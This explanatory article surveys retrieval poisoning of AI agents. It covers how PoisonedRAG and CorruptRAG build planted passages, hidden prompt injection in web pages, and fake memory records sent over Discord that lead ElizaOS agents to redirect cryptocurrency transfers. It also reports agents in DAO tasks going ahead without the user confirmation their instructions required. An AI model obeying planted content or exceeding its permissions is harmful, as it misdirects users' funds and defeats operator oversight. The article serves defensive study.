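# Poisoned and outdated sources in AI agents that retrieve information: documentation, governance proposals and price feeds

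## How AI agents use retrieved information and how it goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a language model uses them to answer. A model's training ends on some date and rarely includes a company's private files. Retrieval lets the model use this morning's news or an internal manual without being retrained. An agent is a language model that can also call tools to take actions such as running code or sending a payment. Many agents retrieve information before they act.

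An agent that relies on retrieved content is only as reliable as that content. Retrieval poisoning occurs when false or outdated retrieved content steers an agent's answer or action, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition includes unintentional cases because an outdated manual can mislead an agent as thoroughly as a forged one.

### The retrieval pipeline

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the standard retrieval-augmented generation procedure into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which answers a query.

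In the offline phase, software cuts each document into passages called chunks. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens as the typical size, where a token is a word or part of a word. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A database stores the vectors. Microsoft's *Vector stores*, the documentation for a file-search tool that developers attach to agents, lists defaults of 800 tokens per chunk, 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, and vectors of 256 numbers.

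When a query arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector **q**. The system compares **q** with the vector **e**ᵢ of each chunk by cosine similarity:

sim(**q**, **e**ᵢ) = (**q** · **e**ᵢ) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**ᵢ‖)

The division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only the angle between them affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Commercial products add further steps. The tool Microsoft describes can rewrite the query, split it into several searches, match keywords as well as meaning, and reorder the results. By default, it passes on at most 20 chunks.

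The retrieved chunks are added to the model's context, the text it works from, alongside the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard template for this step, which instructs the model to answer only from the supplied context and to say when that context is insufficient. The model then writes its answer. An agent may instead call a tool, read the result and search again.

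In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The retriever returns chunks that put revenue at $8 million in 2023 and $10 million in 2024, and the model answers 25%. If someone alters the stored report so that the 2024 figure is $12 million, the retriever returns the same chunks with the altered figure, and the model correctly calculates a rise of 50%. No component has malfunctioned, and faithfulness, a common quality measure, stays at a perfect 1.0. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved chunks support, so it doesn't detect errors in the chunks themselves.

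### What similarity leaves out

The cosine formula uses only the two vectors, so it doesn't account for who wrote the chunk, whether the content is true or whether it still applies. A date in the text may shift the vector slightly, but the ranking has no rule for preferring one chunk to another by date.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that an organisation amends from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions use almost the same words, so they score almost the same for similarity to a question about the policy. A false version would score equally well, and might score higher because an attacker can word it to match the questions users are likely to ask. The PoisonedRAG attack got its planted passages retrieved this way.

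To avoid relying on outdated documents, a retrieval system needs to know each document's validity interval, the period during which its advice applies, rather than the date it was written. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, while one from 2018 may state a fact that holds until 2022. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) proposes favoring newer documents by adding a recency bonus to the similarity score. This helps when the newest document is also the one that applies, but often it isn't.

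*TimelyRAG* (2026) records when each version of a document became available and, separately, the interval [s, e] in which a clause is valid. The distance in time is zero if the question concerns a date inside the interval, and is otherwise counted from the nearest boundary. A fee schedule valid from 1 January to 30 June would have distance zero for a question about May and ten days for a question about 10 July, regardless of when anyone uploaded it. Somebody has to supply the interval, but the author of a manual seldom knows when a later version will replace it, and the person who publishes the later version may never go back to add an end date to the old one.

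An agent that searches more documents still finds conflicting versions, as *VersionRAG* (2025) observes, and needs some other way to choose among them.

### Expired facts, falsehoods and hidden instructions

A stale document is a genuine one that was once correct but no longer applies. It can cause errors without an attacker. For example, a customer-service agent might retrieve last year's returns policy and turn away a customer who is well within the new 60-day limit. Outdated internal documentation played a part in an outage at Amazon in a similar way.

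Other sources contain claims that were never true. For example, someone edits a community wiki so that its page on a popular wallet program links to a copy that steals passwords, and an agent passes the link on to a user. The edit is a planted document, meaning content that someone placed in a source to mislead agents that retrieve it. A typo in the same link would do similar damage.

A source can also contain instructions. A web page about hotels might include a line, invisible to human visitors, that directs any AI agent to forward the user's booking details to a stranger. The model receives its operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved page as one run of text, and it may follow the line as if the user had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. Retrieval poisoning can use prompt injection or rely on false facts alone.

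These cases need different defences. A filter that looks for commands may catch the hotel page, but it will miss the wiki page, which contains only a plausible link. Comparing the wiki with the wallet maker's own site would expose the link. Neither measure helps much with the returns policy, which is authentic but outdated, contains no commands and matches every other old copy.

OWASP (2026), a project that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released its current top ten for language-model applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first and that the list has separate entries for data and model poisoning, misinformation, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which can let attackers poison retrieval results. None of the ten headings mentions outdated content.

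Retrieval poisoning differs from training data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from and so damages the model itself, wherever people use it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, judges training data attacks difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process. The real cases it cites involve systems that kept learning from new input. Users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, in less than 24 hours, and attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Retrieval poisoning requires much less access, since editing one page that the agent will read may be enough. It leaves the model unchanged, so deleting the page usually fixes the problem unless the agent has copied the content into its own memory. However, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) includes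 a definition of data poisoning that covers tampering with embedding data, so some writers would use the same term for a planted document and a corrupted training set.

Retrieval poisoning differs from hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood that no source contains. Retrieval is a standard remedy for hallucination, and in *SoK*, a survey of agents for blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) credit it with better factual accuracy. It works by making the model rely on the retrieved documents, which also exposes the model to bad ones. An operator who has kept the retrieved chunks can fairly easily tell poisoning from hallucination by checking whether they contain the false statement. If they don't, the model made it up or misread something.

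### From a wrong answer to an insecure action

When a model only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on the answer and may catch an error first. An agent with tools acts without that person, by writing a structured request that names a function and its arguments, which the surrounding software executes. An error in the retrieved information can end up in those arguments, for example as the wrong package version to install, account to pay or price at which to sell. The software can check that the request has the right form and that the agent has permission to make it, but a request containing the error will normally pass both checks, so the result is insecure even though the agent worked as designed.

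The harm from a bad source depends on how much the agent may do alone. Romandini and colleagues sort blockchain agents by autonomy. A conversational agent reports information, such as how much of a currency the user holds. An instruction-following agent carries out a specific command, such as swapping one token for another. A goal-directed agent pursues an aim over many steps, such as moving funds among lending services to raise the return. If all three receive the same wrong price, the conversational agent misinforms its user, the instruction-following agent makes one bad trade, and the goal-directed agent may keep trading until somebody notices. The underlying design mistake is third on OWASP's list, under the name "excessive agency", which SC Media describes as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than the job requires.

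The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and external tools and data sources, has helped make it easy to connect agents to tools. A developer who makes a database or a wallet available through MCP can connect it to any agent that supports the protocol. MCP standardizes how information is exchanged, but whoever runs the source is responsible for its accuracy. An agent can therefore have access to both an unreliable source and a means of payment.

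### Blockchains and the agents that use them

Many of the clearest cases come from blockchain finance, because mistakes there cost money and are hard to undo. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, with no central authority to approve or cancel entries. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that anyone can call a smart contract's functions, and that in most cases nobody, including its creator, can change its code once it is deployed.

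A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members vote on proposals that can change contracts or spend funds. An agent may read the text of a proposal before it acts. A price feed, also called an oracle, reports prices to a contract or an agent. Contracts depend on such services for facts from outside the blockchain. For instance, a lending contract may use a feed to check whether a borrower's collateral still covers the loan.

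Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares an ordinary web lookup with a blockchain transaction. A program can repeat a lookup, a wrong result does little harm, and the access key has a limited scope. A transaction is final, an error can mean permanent loss, and whoever holds the private key controls the funds. Other traders can also see a pending transaction and profit by placing their own before or after it. Finality has exceptions, since issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze or confiscate them, as Marino and Juels note. But they also recount how an agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. They describe this as an accident with no misleading source involved, but a payment based on a poisoned page would be just as hard to recover.

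*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since revised with data up to 1 September 2026, gives the fullest count of what these agents do at present. It classifies 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and have a traded token. Of these, 185 offer agents for trading and portfolio management, and 107 offer investment analysis. Griffain's agents make recurring purchases or sell when a token reaches a chosen market value. One Click Crypto recommends a portfolio based on a user's transaction history and sets it up. Aixbt monitors market talk and the movements of large investors, and Hey Anon lets people manage their holdings by typing requests in plain language. All of this depends on retrieved prices, news or documentation.

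The classification is based largely on how projects describe themselves, so it is better evidence of what companies offer than of how much money agents move. Where Shen and colleagues could measure activity directly, the sums were small. On one widely used blockchain, they found 432,913 payments totaling $130,171 through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. The total excludes trading by agents.

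Newer kinds of blockchain account let an owner give an agent limited authority and take it back later. Shen and colleagues found that only 2 of the 560 code repositories they collected refer to the two main standards for such accounts, and they conclude that most agents still act from a bare private key or from their operator's own wallet. This is worrying because such an agent can spend whatever the key controls. The standards written specifically for agents are even newer. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, counted 13 on the Ethereum blockchain, of which 2 had reached final status, though they add that developers often deploy drafts.

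Full autonomy is arriving unevenly. In 2025, Romandini and colleagues called goal-directed agents largely experimental. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, which also covers conventional finance, Gong (2026) wrote that autonomous trading was moving from prototype to early deployment, and expected agents to work mostly as supervised assistants in the near term.

The gap between proposed and actual uses of agents is widest in governance. Of the 855 projects, 91 mention governance, and Shen and colleagues read the 44 that do so in a sentence that also names an agent. In 23 of those, the sentence meant only that holders of the project's token may vote, and in another 11 it described rules for controlling agents. In the remaining 10, agents themselves take part in governance, including a voting delegate from the company Autonolas. Vendors also advertise agents that summarise proposals and flag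 security flaws before a vote. The survey found designs for agents that check whether a DAO has carried out what its members approved, but no project that reported one in production.

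## False entries planted in knowledge bases and agent memory

Most research on planted documents builds on *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), who describe it as the first knowledge corruption attack on retrieval-augmented generation. Earlier, in 2023, Zhong and colleagues produced strings of random characters that retrievers would select for many kinds of questions, but gibberish can't lead a model to any particular answer. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses both a question and the wrong answer the model should give. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts to the database, but can't read what is already there or query the model that will answer.

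### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Suppose the attacker has M target questions, and wants the answer Rᵢ to question Qᵢ. Call the database D, the set of planted texts Γ, and the k texts that the retriever returns from the two combined E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ). The attacker tries to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

where 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is just the attack success rate, the share of target questions that get the target answer. An attacker who can't see the database or the model has no way to maximise it directly, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that each planted text should meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank among the k texts most similar to the question. Under the generation condition, a model that reads only this text must give the target answer.

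The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank at the top of the search results but give the model no false information. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the text retrieved and I carries the falsehood. A language model drafts I in about 30 words. The attacker then tests whether the draft makes their own model give the target answer, and asks for a new draft if it doesn't. One to three drafts were enough on average.

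The piece S gets the text retrieved, and how the attacker writes it depends on whether they have access to the retriever. Without access, the attacker uses the question as S, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. Some retrievers are free to download, and an attacker who has the one the system uses can adjust the words of S, step by step, to raise the similarity score of the whole text. This took about 26 seconds per text.

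Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard question sets, each with its own database: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). From each set, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts per question in the database. The retriever passed the five most similar texts to the model. When the attacker had no access to the retriever and the model was Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, which included GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2, the success rate was at least 88%. Giving the attacker access to the retriever hardly helped, and on HotpotQA it lowered PaLM 2's success rate from 99% to 94%.

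Partial versions of the attack confirm that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, planting only the question succeeded 3% of the time, although the retriever picked the text every time. Planting only the falsehood limited success to 69%, because the retriever often missed it. But on HotpotQA the falsehood alone reached 100%, so a false statement on the right subject can sometimes be retrieved without the question attached.

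Planting five texts among millions is less impressive than it sounds, because the size of the database matters little if the model is given only five texts from it. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the texts it was given were planted. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return 50 texts, so that planted ones made up about a tenth, the success rate on HotpotQA fell sharply to 41%, but even then the false minority could still decide the answer.

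They tested three other defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. A filter for unnatural text couldn't separate planted from genuine passages, because a language model had written the planted ones in fluent English. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, since no two planted texts were identical. An operator would also struggle to notice the attack in ordinary use. Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, 0.3% brought up a planted text and none got a different answer.

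Zou and colleagues also ran the attack on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. The agent resisted somewhat better than the plain system, but the attack still succeeded on 72% of the questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. This agent could only search and answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent can spend money or run code.

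### CorruptRAG needs one text

PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, which takes a lot of work and leaves a lot of evidence. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so the planted texts outnumber the relevant ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is limited to one text per question.

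Like PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG starts the planted text with the question so that the retriever finds it. The text then describes the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as the one that the latest data support. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which is rarely secret. One version (CorruptRAG-AS) fills in a fixed template, and the other (CorruptRAG-AK) has a language model turn the template into natural prose. Across four OpenAI models and the same three sets of questions, the two versions succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text and without access to the retriever, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

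CorruptRAG exploits models' useful tendency to prefer updated information. A model should prefer a new 60-day returns policy to the old 30-day one, and the planted text is written to look like the new policy. Telling a model to trust the most recent source is an obvious remedy for outdated documents, but it would probably make this attack stronger.

Tests of defences also support the distinction between false facts and hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen retrieved texts for attacks. It caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, which contain no commands. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged a fifth of the clean texts. Adding more correct passages to the context cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. The extra passages repeat an answer that the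 planted CorruptRAG text labels as outdated.

### Where the attacks weaken

Both papers used databases that state most answers only once or twice. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They ran 13 attacks and 7 defences on five sets of questions, then on two enlarged versions of each, which contain progressively more passages stating the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions by default.

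| Attack on Natural Questions | Original database | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, natural prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The attacks collapse mainly because correct passages displace the planted ones from the top five results. In the large expansion, the retriever seldom returned a planted text. The high success rates therefore hold for facts that few documents mention. It would be hard to convince an agent that Paris is not the capital of France, but the current contract address of a small lending service may appear on a single page, so a planted entry would have few correct passages to outrank. Much of what agents look up before acting also appears in few documents.

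PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on the original database, well below the 97% reported in the 2024 paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to using a different model, since Google has withdrawn PaLM 2. They also describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as clearly more resistant than the nine other models they tested. Their results support this for planted instructions, which worked 65% of the time on Claude and 94% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. But Claude was no more resistant than GPT-4o to plain falsehoods, with PoisonedRAG succeeding on 56% of questions for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o.

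These experiments also left out the reordering step that many commercial systems include, in which a model called a reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker only on clean data and attached the target question to every candidate, so planted texts no longer gained an advantage from containing it. With the small model Llama3-8B answering Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of the template version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

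A plain false passage without the question attached lost much less, from 37.0% to 27.6%. The reranker was good at removing texts that relied on the attached question to get retrieved, but not very good at removing false claims. Yang and colleagues then built an attack to get past it, using confident encyclopedia-style prose and changes to about 1% of the characters. The character changes require access to the reranker, but the prose also works without them.

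Some of these figures are inflated because most of the studies count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentions the false claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and found the target answer in 60 of Llama-3-8B's replies. A second model classified only 35 replies as endorsing the claim and 9 as unclear. In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared the two ways of counting and found little difference, but almost all the text their model read was planted, so little of it contradicted the false claims.

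How attack success is counted matters even more once a defence is in place. TrustRAG, a defence that groups retrieved passages and filters out suspicious ones, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% on Natural Questions in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. In Dahal and Xiong's test with a single planted passage, 60 of 100 replies contained the target answer with or without TrustRAG, but the number that endorsed it fell from 35 to 11 with the defence. An instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence instead raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

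### Results on newer models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, and newer ones might resist the attacks better. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five attacks on eight models in August, planting one text of at most 100 words per question. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the success rates for five of the models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order. CorruptRAG here is the natural-prose version, and the last column gives results for a directly planted instruction.

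| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 / 73 / 61% | 77 / 85 / 70% | 50 / 57 / 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25% | 44 / 57 / 36% | 41 / 59 / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40% | 82 / 91 / 80% | 92 / 99 / 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30% | 76 / 91 / 69% | 54 / 57 / 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35% | 60 / 49 / 46% | 34 / 35 / 43% |

Newer models have not become steadily better at resisting these attacks. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on every attack in the table, and GPT-5.5 gave CorruptRAG's answer to 91 of 100 HotpotQA questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the target answer as a successful attack, so the true rates are probably lower. Nobody has rescored these replies, so it is hard to say how much lower.

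Their own attack, DenialRAG, names the correct answer and gives a plausible reason why older sources were wrong to report it. Its success rate was 86% to 94% on Mistral-7B but only 31% to 44% on GPT-5.5. As with CorruptRAG, denying the correct answer made the attack more effective. When they removed the denial and left only the false assertion, the success rate dropped by about 17 percentage points on average across the four models they used for this test.

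More capable models can even be easier to fool. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a falsehood over linked documents, which the model must combine to reach the false conclusion. It succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini Flash and 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to make the connection. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a different attack succeeded less often on the stronger models, with rates of 93.3% on Llama 4, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.7% on GPT-5.3. These three rates all match whole fifteenths (14/15, 9/15 and 7/15), so the samples may be very small. None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

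*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies agents that act, whereas the earlier studies all measure answers. It tests security agents that look for ways into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and consult public write-ups by people who have solved similar problems. The researchers wrote false write-ups, for example one claiming that a real weakness could not be exploited, and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on the false claim.

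Whether an agent accepted a planted write-up depended largely on what else it could check. In one exercise, the agent found the write-up, saw that the program's source code contradicted it, and ignored it. In another, the false claim concerned an outside component that the agent couldn't inspect, and the agent abandoned the correct line of attack. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted, but both accepted others. When there was no competing write-up, the agents adopted the false one in every comparison run (5 out of 5 for Claude, and 9 out of 9 each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini). Park and colleagues set up those runs to favour the attacker, withholding correct write-ups where necessary. That may be realistic for a newly discovered vulnerability, because the first write-up is sometimes the only one.

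### False memories in ElizaOS agents

An agent's record of its own past conversations is even harder to check. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that chat on platforms such as Discord and X and can hold a cryptocurrency wallet. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that bots built with it managed more than $25 million. Plug-in programs hold the private keys and send the payments, so the language model never sees a key, but the model decides when to call the plug-in and what address to give it.

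Patlan and colleagues began with ordinary prompt injection. They connected an agent to an X account and replied to that account with a request to transfer 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to their own address. The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then with real money on the main one. They then marked all text from X as untrusted data and instructed the model not to act on it, which stopped the attack.

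However, the fix failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS kept its whole conversation history in an external database and fed it back to the model as context. If that history included a successful transfer, a new transfer request looked normal. This suggested a better attack, in which the attacker writes entries into the history directly.

The attacker sends the agent a Discord message containing an invented record of earlier exchanges, written in the format ElizaOS uses for its memory, followed by a harmless question (about flowers, in the demonstration). The agent answers the question and stores the entire message. Later, a different user on X asks the agent to send ether to someone. The agent retrieves the false record along with the genuine history and sends the ether to the attacker's address. A filter that inspects requests would not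 detect the attack, because the user's request is legitimate.

Anyone who could message the bot on Discord could write to its memory without a password or database access, because the agent itself made the entry. ElizaOS stored the history outside the running program, so the entry persisted across sessions and restarts. The entry also carried over from Discord to X because all plug-ins and users shared one history. ElizaOS had no separate check on whether a transfer matched what the user wanted.

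Patlan and colleagues demonstrated a second route, in which the attacker edits the database directly. This requires a break-in, an insider or a badly configured server, though they note that many ElizaOS bots keep their memory in online storage. All the transfers redirected by false memories, by either route, took place on test networks. Only the plain prompt injection moved real money, which belonged to the researchers.

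CrAIBench measures the problem more widely, using 135 simulated blockchain tasks and 564 attacks on them. Each task takes several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order. The attacks try to change a recipient, swap one token for another or alter a vote in a DAO. Each attack comes in two forms, one with the malicious text in data that the agent looks up during the task and the other with it in a summary of the agent's past actions. An attack succeeds only if it produces the result the attacker wanted in the simulated world, such as a changed vote. A reply that only mentions the attacker's goal doesn't count.

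Memory attacks succeeded more often than attacks through looked-up data on all four models tested: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. On Sonnet 3.7, attacks through looked-up data almost never worked, while memory attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time. This was true even though the attacks through looked-up data used the most persuasive wording from earlier research, including the user's name, and the memory attacks had only a neutral introduction. Warnings in the agent's instructions greatly weakened attacks through looked-up data. They did much less against memory attacks, and in the DAO tasks agents often went ahead even when their instructions required them to ask the user first.

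CrAIBench tests only what PoisonedRAG calls the generation condition, because it places the false entry straight into the model's context. The 55.1% figure is therefore the chance that an agent acts on a false memory once someone has planted it and the system has retrieved it. CrAIBench doesn't measure how often an attacker could get that far, and the Discord demonstration covers only one framework. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

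Training helped more than instructions did. Patlan and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with examples of false memories added, and on 3,000 ordinary requests. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the share of tasks the agent completed correctly under attack rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. The test used only 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks, and there are no results for longer tasks or for an attacker who adapts to the training.

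### Who can write to the source?

A sceptic could say that if attackers can already write to a company's database, the company has more serious security problems than a wrong answer about who runs OpenAI.

The objection is weak for public sources. Many systems draw on Wikipedia, forums and web pages that strangers can edit or create. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which its authors considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Because the attack needs only one text, one edited paragraph or new page is enough. Park and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to write each of their false write-ups, which an attacker could publish on GitHub or a blog for free. Planted pages on the open web have already led ChatGPT to recommend fraudulent services.

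Still, an agent won't necessarily read a text just because an attacker can publish it. In the question-answering experiments, researchers inserted the planted text directly into the database, and even Park and colleagues used a private copy of theirs, so nobody had to get an edit past Wikipedia's volunteers or a new page past a search engine's ranking. A passage that opens by repeating a question word for word would look odd in an encyclopedia article. The attacker must also guess what users will ask, although the modest effect of rewording suggests that a rough guess is enough. The success rates therefore apply only once the text is in the database, and getting it there is sometimes the hardest step, so a figure of 90% is not the chance that an attack on an operator's system will work.

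The objection is stronger for private databases. An outsider can't normally edit an internal manual, so a false entry would have to come through an employee, a stolen account or a document imported from elsewhere. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that a contributor with permission to change one entry in a company wiki would be enough for their attack. Far fewer people have that permission than have internet access, but in a large company they may number in the thousands, with few vetted for the risk they pose to the company's AI agent.

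The objection that attackers lack write access mostly fails for agent memory, because a chatbot that remembers its conversations lets everyone it talks to add to its memory. A company can keep strangers out of its wiki, but an ElizaOS bot on a public Discord server is meant to talk with them. Patlan and colleagues recommend keeping memories strictly separate and verifying stored entries before an agent relies on them. If each user had a separate history, the false record from Discord would have reached only the person who wrote it.

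## Outdated documents: the Amazon outage and tests of superseded advice

Amazon's retail website had several outages in the first week of March 2026, and the company later linked one of them to an old page on an internal wiki. This was retrieval poisoning, although nobody had planted the page.

### What Amazon has disclosed

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon called engineers to a "deep dive" on a run of incidents, and the briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see their accounts and product prices for about six hours. She adds that someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the internal document before the meeting.

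In a rebuttal published on 11 March, Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", blaming a user error by an engineering team and systems that let the error do more damage than it should have.

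Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, finds Amazon's account unconvincing, since an AI tool that reads stale documents and gives bad advice has contributed to the failure even if it wrote no code. That seems right, because Amazon's account works only if "cause" means the last safeguard that failed. But Amazon does have a point about the safeguards, because a system that one mistaken change can bring down is fragile wherever the mistake came from. An engineer who read the same wiki page without AI might have made the same error, but might also have noticed the page's age, which an AI summary can easily leave out.

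Amazon hasn't said which incident involved the wiki. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two incidents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI tool Q was part of the trigger. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a six-hour outage after somebody deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. If this is accurate, the wiki page probably contributed to the smaller incident on 2 March, not to the outage. Amazon hasn't confirmed this account, and its statement doesn't mention Q.

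Amazon also hasn't disclosed what the wiki page described, how long it had been out of date, what the engineer changed, or whether the tool showed its source. The type of tool is uncertain too, since Roytburg quotes the statement as referring to "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool". The word "inferred" could mean either that the wiki contained the bad advice or that the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it. With so little detail, the incident can't show how readily models follow outdated documents or what would stop them, but experiments can test both.

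### The stale-document study

The most direct experiment is *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026). It collects 317 "knowledge reversals", or questions whose official answer has changed, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but official guidance has since moved away from this. In law, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had for four decades required courts to defer to federal agencies. Every reversal includes a current and a superseded answer, each with a document derived from a dated official source.

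The researchers first asked a model each question without any document. They kept the questions it answered correctly, then asked them again with the outdated document in the context. The poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ ŷ(qᵢ, dᵢ, t) ≠ yᵢ* ]

where E is the set of questions the model got right unaided, and the sum runs over that set. For question qᵢ, dᵢ is the outdated document, t is a date after the document stopped applying, ŷ is the model's answer and yᵢ* is the current answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself. With the outdated document it got 39 of those 51 wrong, so its poisoning rate was 76%. Restricting the count to E excludes errors that the model would have made anyway.

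Each document contained only a year and a recommended action. In the main version of the test, Ahmed and colleagues labeled the document as the most current one and instructed the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. The wrong label and the instruction together made the test harsh, so the researchers also varied the two separately on the medical questions.

| Label and instruction | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
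|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, instruction to follow | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, instruction to follow | 76% | 66% |

Even with a neutral label and no instruction, the outdated document made about a third of the correct answers wrong. Adding the instruction roughly doubled that share, making 19 more answers wrong in each model and correcting none. Operators often give similar instructions, since a standard RAG template includes one to answer only from the supplied context, so the higher figures may be closer to ordinary use than they look.

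The next table gives poisoning rates by subject. The four open models had both the label and the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
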